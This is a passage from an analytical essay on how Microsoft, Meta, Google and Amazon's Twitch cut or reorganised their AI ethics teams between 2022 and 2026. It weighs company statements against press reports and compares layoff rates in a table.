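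Microsoft seems to have found that it still needed somebody to do this work. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as chatbots that remember their users, and to advise product teams on risks that formal policy might not yet address. This resembles the work that the former Ethics and Society member described as creating rules where there were none. Because the Office also runs the Sensitive Use reviews, the programme's advice may carry more weight than the old team's memos did.

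It is still hard to judge how often anyone at Microsoft stops a launch. The company's case studies of Copilot for Security, GitHub Copilot and Bing's new image models describe changes to the products, but all end in a release. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower process to cover AI concerns, so embedded staff can raise them without going through their own managers. The Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives led by Smith and Kevin Scott, sits above them all. Scott has far more authority to delay a product than Ethics and Society had, but according to Montgomery, demand for speed from Scott and one other executive led to the team's reduction.

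## Meta, Google and Amazon, and the claim that ethics work was disposable

Microsoft eventually published enough figures for outsiders to check part of its defence. Meta, Google and Amazon have published much less, and the record of their cuts consists mostly of press reports and short statements from spokespeople.

### Meta's two teams

Meta had two teams with similar names. Responsible Innovation, which it closed in September 2022, advised on the harms of all new products and features, not just those that used AI. Responsible AI dealt with the company's AI systems and lasted another 14 months.

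Margaret Stewart, a Meta vice president, set up Responsible Innovation. The team employed engineers and people with backgrounds in civil rights and ethics, and it consulted privacy specialists, users and academics outside the company. In 2021 Stewart published a blog post explaining her optimism about the team. According to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*, the team's leader, Zvika Krieger, left in early 2022, and Meta gave no reason for closing the team that September. Taylor linked the closure to Meta's falling revenue and to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's warning in July that teams would shrink. But Meta said that most of the 20 to 24 members would move to other jobs in the company, in which case closing the team saved few salaries.

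Meta did not guarantee new jobs to members of the disbanded team, but its spokesman Eric Porterfield said the work was "more of a priority than ever, not less", according to a CNET report excerpted in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. He said the "overwhelming majority" of the team were doing similar work elsewhere at Meta, and that product teams had more people working on responsible innovation than two years before.

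The first of these claims has some support. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported that most former members were still at Meta the following March, after the company had laid off 13% of its workforce. That information also came from Meta, though, and "most" of 24 people could mean anywhere from 13 to 23. Porterfield's comparison with two years earlier is less informative because Meta had hired heavily in between. The number of people doing this work could have risen while their share of the staff fell.

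Responsible AI had already lost some of its separate status in the summer of 2022, when Meta reorganised all its AI staff and folded the group into a team called Social Impact. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a general shift of Meta's AI teams towards its products and gives earlier examples from Microsoft and Google. Meta was therefore treating its ethics staff much like its other AI staff, but the move was riskier for them because their job sometimes meant arguing against a launch.

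In March 2023 Esteban Arcaute, who directed Responsible AI, told Bove that the subject "continues to be a priority at Meta". Eight months later Meta broke up what remained of the team. Some members had lost their jobs earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most of the rest moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the reassigned staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, as IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reported.

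The 2023 break-up is better evidence for the critics than the 2022 closure. The team worked specifically on AI, its director had recently said the work was a priority, and Meta had spent the year releasing generative AI tools. Carvill gave an assurance much like Arcaute's, without figures to support it.

### Meta's risk-review cuts in 2025

Meta made another round of cuts in October 2025, in its risk division. These were not about AI ethics, although some coverage suggested they were. In a memo dated 29 October, Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for Meta's products, told the division's staff that automated checks were replacing many manual reviews, so "we don't need as many roles". Sources told the New York Times that at least 100 people were losing their jobs or moving to other ones.

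CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* includes "AI safety" staff among those affected, but the teams it lists managed product risk, shared services, and security and privacy. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* concludes that they were probably the people who carried out Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Under it, Meta paid $5 billion and accepted stricter privacy controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039. A week before Protti's memo, Meta had also cut 600 jobs from its AI research and development division, which was not an ethics team either.

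Meta was legally required to keep running its privacy programme, but it could cut privacy staff by using software. A law requiring bias audits might likewise guarantee that people or software carried them out, but it might not save an ethics team.

### Google's denial and its later moves

The evidence on Google is the thinnest. The Financial Times reported cuts there, citing an anonymous source. When Bove asked about them, a Google spokesperson replied, "These claims are inaccurate," and said the company was continuing to invest in its responsible AI teams.

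Google did not say which claims were wrong or how many people it employed in those teams. It could have laid off a few people and kept funding the rest, so the two accounts may not conflict. Alphabet cut so many jobs that winter that some were very likely in responsible AI. Without figures, there is no way to tell whether Google cut these teams more heavily than others.

Google has reorganised the work at least twice since. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that other responsibility teams had recently joined the central trust and safety group, where Google was spending more on testing AI. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more "red team" tests,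 in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. He announced no cuts to these teams.

In August 2026, news emerged that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about the team's access. The team's work seems to go beyond AI ethics, and this too was a move rather than a layoff.

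At ninety people, the team is several times the size of any that Meta, Microsoft and Twitter closed or gutted, so Google had clearly not given up this work. But its new position is odd, because Pichai argued in 2024 that responsible AI staff should sit near the people building the models, and the 2026 move took this team further away. The team may gain some freedom from DeepMind's launch dates, but it joins an organisation whose job includes presenting Google favourably to governments, and which may not welcome bad news about a new model.

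### Amazon's cut was at Twitch

Amazon's case concerns one subsidiary, Twitch. Kerr (2023) reported on 20 March that Twitch was laying off just over 400 people. Its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said users and revenue had grown more slowly than expected. Amazon announced about 9,000 further job cuts the same day, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch lays off more than 400 employees*.

Twitch's handful of responsible AI staff lost their jobs in this round. A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that every team working on AI products would now be accountable for bias. Amazon did not immediately answer Bove's questions, so there is no public account from the company to check this against. The cut is also weak evidence about responsible AI staff elsewhere in Amazon, such as in its cloud computing business.

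Twitch's version of embedding was the weakest of the three. Microsoft and Meta moved at least some specialists into product teams, but Twitch apparently handed the duty to product teams and laid off the specialists. If Twitch had been running the job-advert feature described earlier, its engineers would have had to notice the gap between men and women themselves while trying to meet the launch date.

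### What the critics claimed

At the end of March 2023, surveys in the Financial Times and the Washington Post presented these scattered cuts as a trend. Bove pointed out that other publications had already reported many of the layoffs in the Financial Times survey. There were therefore fewer separate cuts than headlines about them. The Financial Times survey came out on the same day as an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Elon Musk signed the letter less than five months after Twitter laid off nearly all of its ethics team.

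Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at DeepMind, told the Financial Times he was shocked that companies were cutting their AI ethics teams when "you need more of those teams than ever". Josh Simons, who had researched AI ethics at Facebook, thought the teams were among the few groups inside large technology companies that made engineers think about the people their systems affected. He said that without them, algorithms would be "at the mercy of advertising departments".

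Timnit Gebru, who had left Google after the dispute over her paper, was harsher and called such teams "window dressing". Other critics make the same complaint when they accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means setting up an ethics office, advertising it as proof of good conduct, and dropping it when it becomes inconvenient. Meta's timing fits this rather well, since Stewart's optimistic blog post appeared only a year before the team closed.

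Simons and Gebru can't both be entirely right, because teams that were only for show could not have been one of the few checks on engineers, and closing them would have removed little real protection. The best way to reconcile the two views is to separate what executives wanted from what the staff did. A company may hire ethicists mainly for its reputation and still get useful work from them, as Microsoft did with the Bing Image Creator memo. It can then ignore the work, or end it, once reputation matters less than speed.

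Rumman Chowdhury's view was more mixed. She saw possible gains in moving the work into product teams, even though she had just lost her own central team at Twitter.

Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat in November 2022 that she had at first worried her clients would copy Twitter's cuts. Instead she noticed a "sense of resolve" to do better and put responsible AI into practice. Dataiku sold AI software to these clients, so she had an interest in saying so. Two years later Lisa Talia Moretti, a consultant in Britain who advised businesses on AI ethics, found that jobs in her field had "fallen off a cliff", according to The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025). These two accounts are not enough to establish what happened to demand for AI ethics work across the industry.

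### The downturn

The companies' best defence is that they were cutting almost everything. Bove put technology layoffs since the start of 2022 at more than 300,000. The known ethics cuts affected about 53 people: up to 24 at Meta, 17 at Twitter, seven at Microsoft and, at a guess, five at Twitch. Fewer lost their jobs, because most of Meta's team stayed. Even 53 would be about one in 5,700 of the layoffs.

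That fraction mostly reflects how few ethics staff there were before the cuts, so a comparison with another small team is more useful. In November 2022 Meta laid off all of Probability, a research group of about 50 people that did no ethics work. One of its researchers told VentureBeat that 19 people worked on Bayesian modelling, a way of handling uncertainty, and 17 on AI for designing chips and on compilers, which turn code into instructions for a computer. Nine others worked on ranking and recommendations, and five on making machine learning more efficient.

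Georgios Gousios, a former member of Meta's Probability group, said it invented tools to make other teams more efficient. Nantas Nardelli, a scientist at another company, thought that such research might become the backbone of machine learning products in five to ten years. Like the ethics teams, Probability served other teams and would take years to show results. Meta closed it even though its research was supposed to help the company build things faster. That makes it more likely that ethics teams were vulnerable because of their place in the company, and less likely that executives singled them out for raising objections.

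This is only one team, though, and Meta may have had reasons for closing it that it never made public. The comparison also fits Microsoft badly, because John Montgomery told his staff plainly that pressure for speed had led the company to shrink their team.

### Comparing the layoff rates

If companies treated ethics staff as more disposable than other employees, we would expect them to have laid off ethics staff at a higher rate. The table compares the rates that can be calculated. The company-wide figure for Twitch assumes a total staff of about 2,500.

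| Group | Jobs lost | Rate in the group | Rate across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ethics team | 17 of 18 | 94% | About 50% |
| Twitch's responsible AI team | All of a handful | 100% | 16% |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | 7 of 7 | 100% | About 5% |
| All of Microsoft's responsible AI staff | 7 of 357 | 2% | About 5% |
| Microsoft's full-time responsible AI staff | 7 of 136 | 5% | About 5% |
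| Meta's Probability team (no ethics work) | All of about 50 | 100% | 13% |

Meta's Responsible Innovation team is missing because Meta never said how many members lost their jobs, and Google released no figures at all.

The rates of 94% and 100% come from teams that made the news because companies had closed or nearly closed them, so they can't show whether ethics teams were cut more heavily than others. If a company with 1,000 teams of ten people closed 50 teams at random, it would lay off 5% of its staff. A reporter who looked only at the closed teams would find a layoff rate of 100%, whatever those teams worked on.

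The likelihood of Twitter's figure arising by chance depends on how the company chose whom to cut. If Twitter had tossed a coin for each employee, a team of 18 would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of losing at least 17 members. If it had tossed one coin for each team, this team would have had an even chance of being eliminated. Real layoffs fall somewhere between the two, and Twitter has not explained how it chose. The loss of 17 people is strong evidence that somebody decided to cut the team as a whole, but weak evidence that they did so because it worked on ethics.

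A fair test would compare job losses among everyone who worked on responsible AI at the five companies in the summer of 2022, including those in teams that survived, with losses among other staff who brought in no revenue. Only Microsoft has published anything close to the numbers needed, and by its figures responsible AI staff did no worse than its employees in general.

Those figures are reconstructed from Natasha Crampton's count of nearly 350 people, 129 of them full time, in May 2023, about two months after the team closed. Adding back the seven gives 357 and 136, assuming nobody else joined or left in between. If 50 of the 350 had joined after the closure, the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.3%. A bigger problem is that the seven are only the layoffs that became public. If Microsoft had laid off another 11 people who worked on responsible AI, the overall rate would have been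 about 5%, the same as for the whole company.

Headcount also doesn't measure authority. Crampton's total counts a salesperson who spends part of the week on responsible AI the same as an official who can impose conditions on a risky product. The seven people in Ethics and Society had no such power, so losing them may have changed fewer launches than losing one senior reviewer would have.
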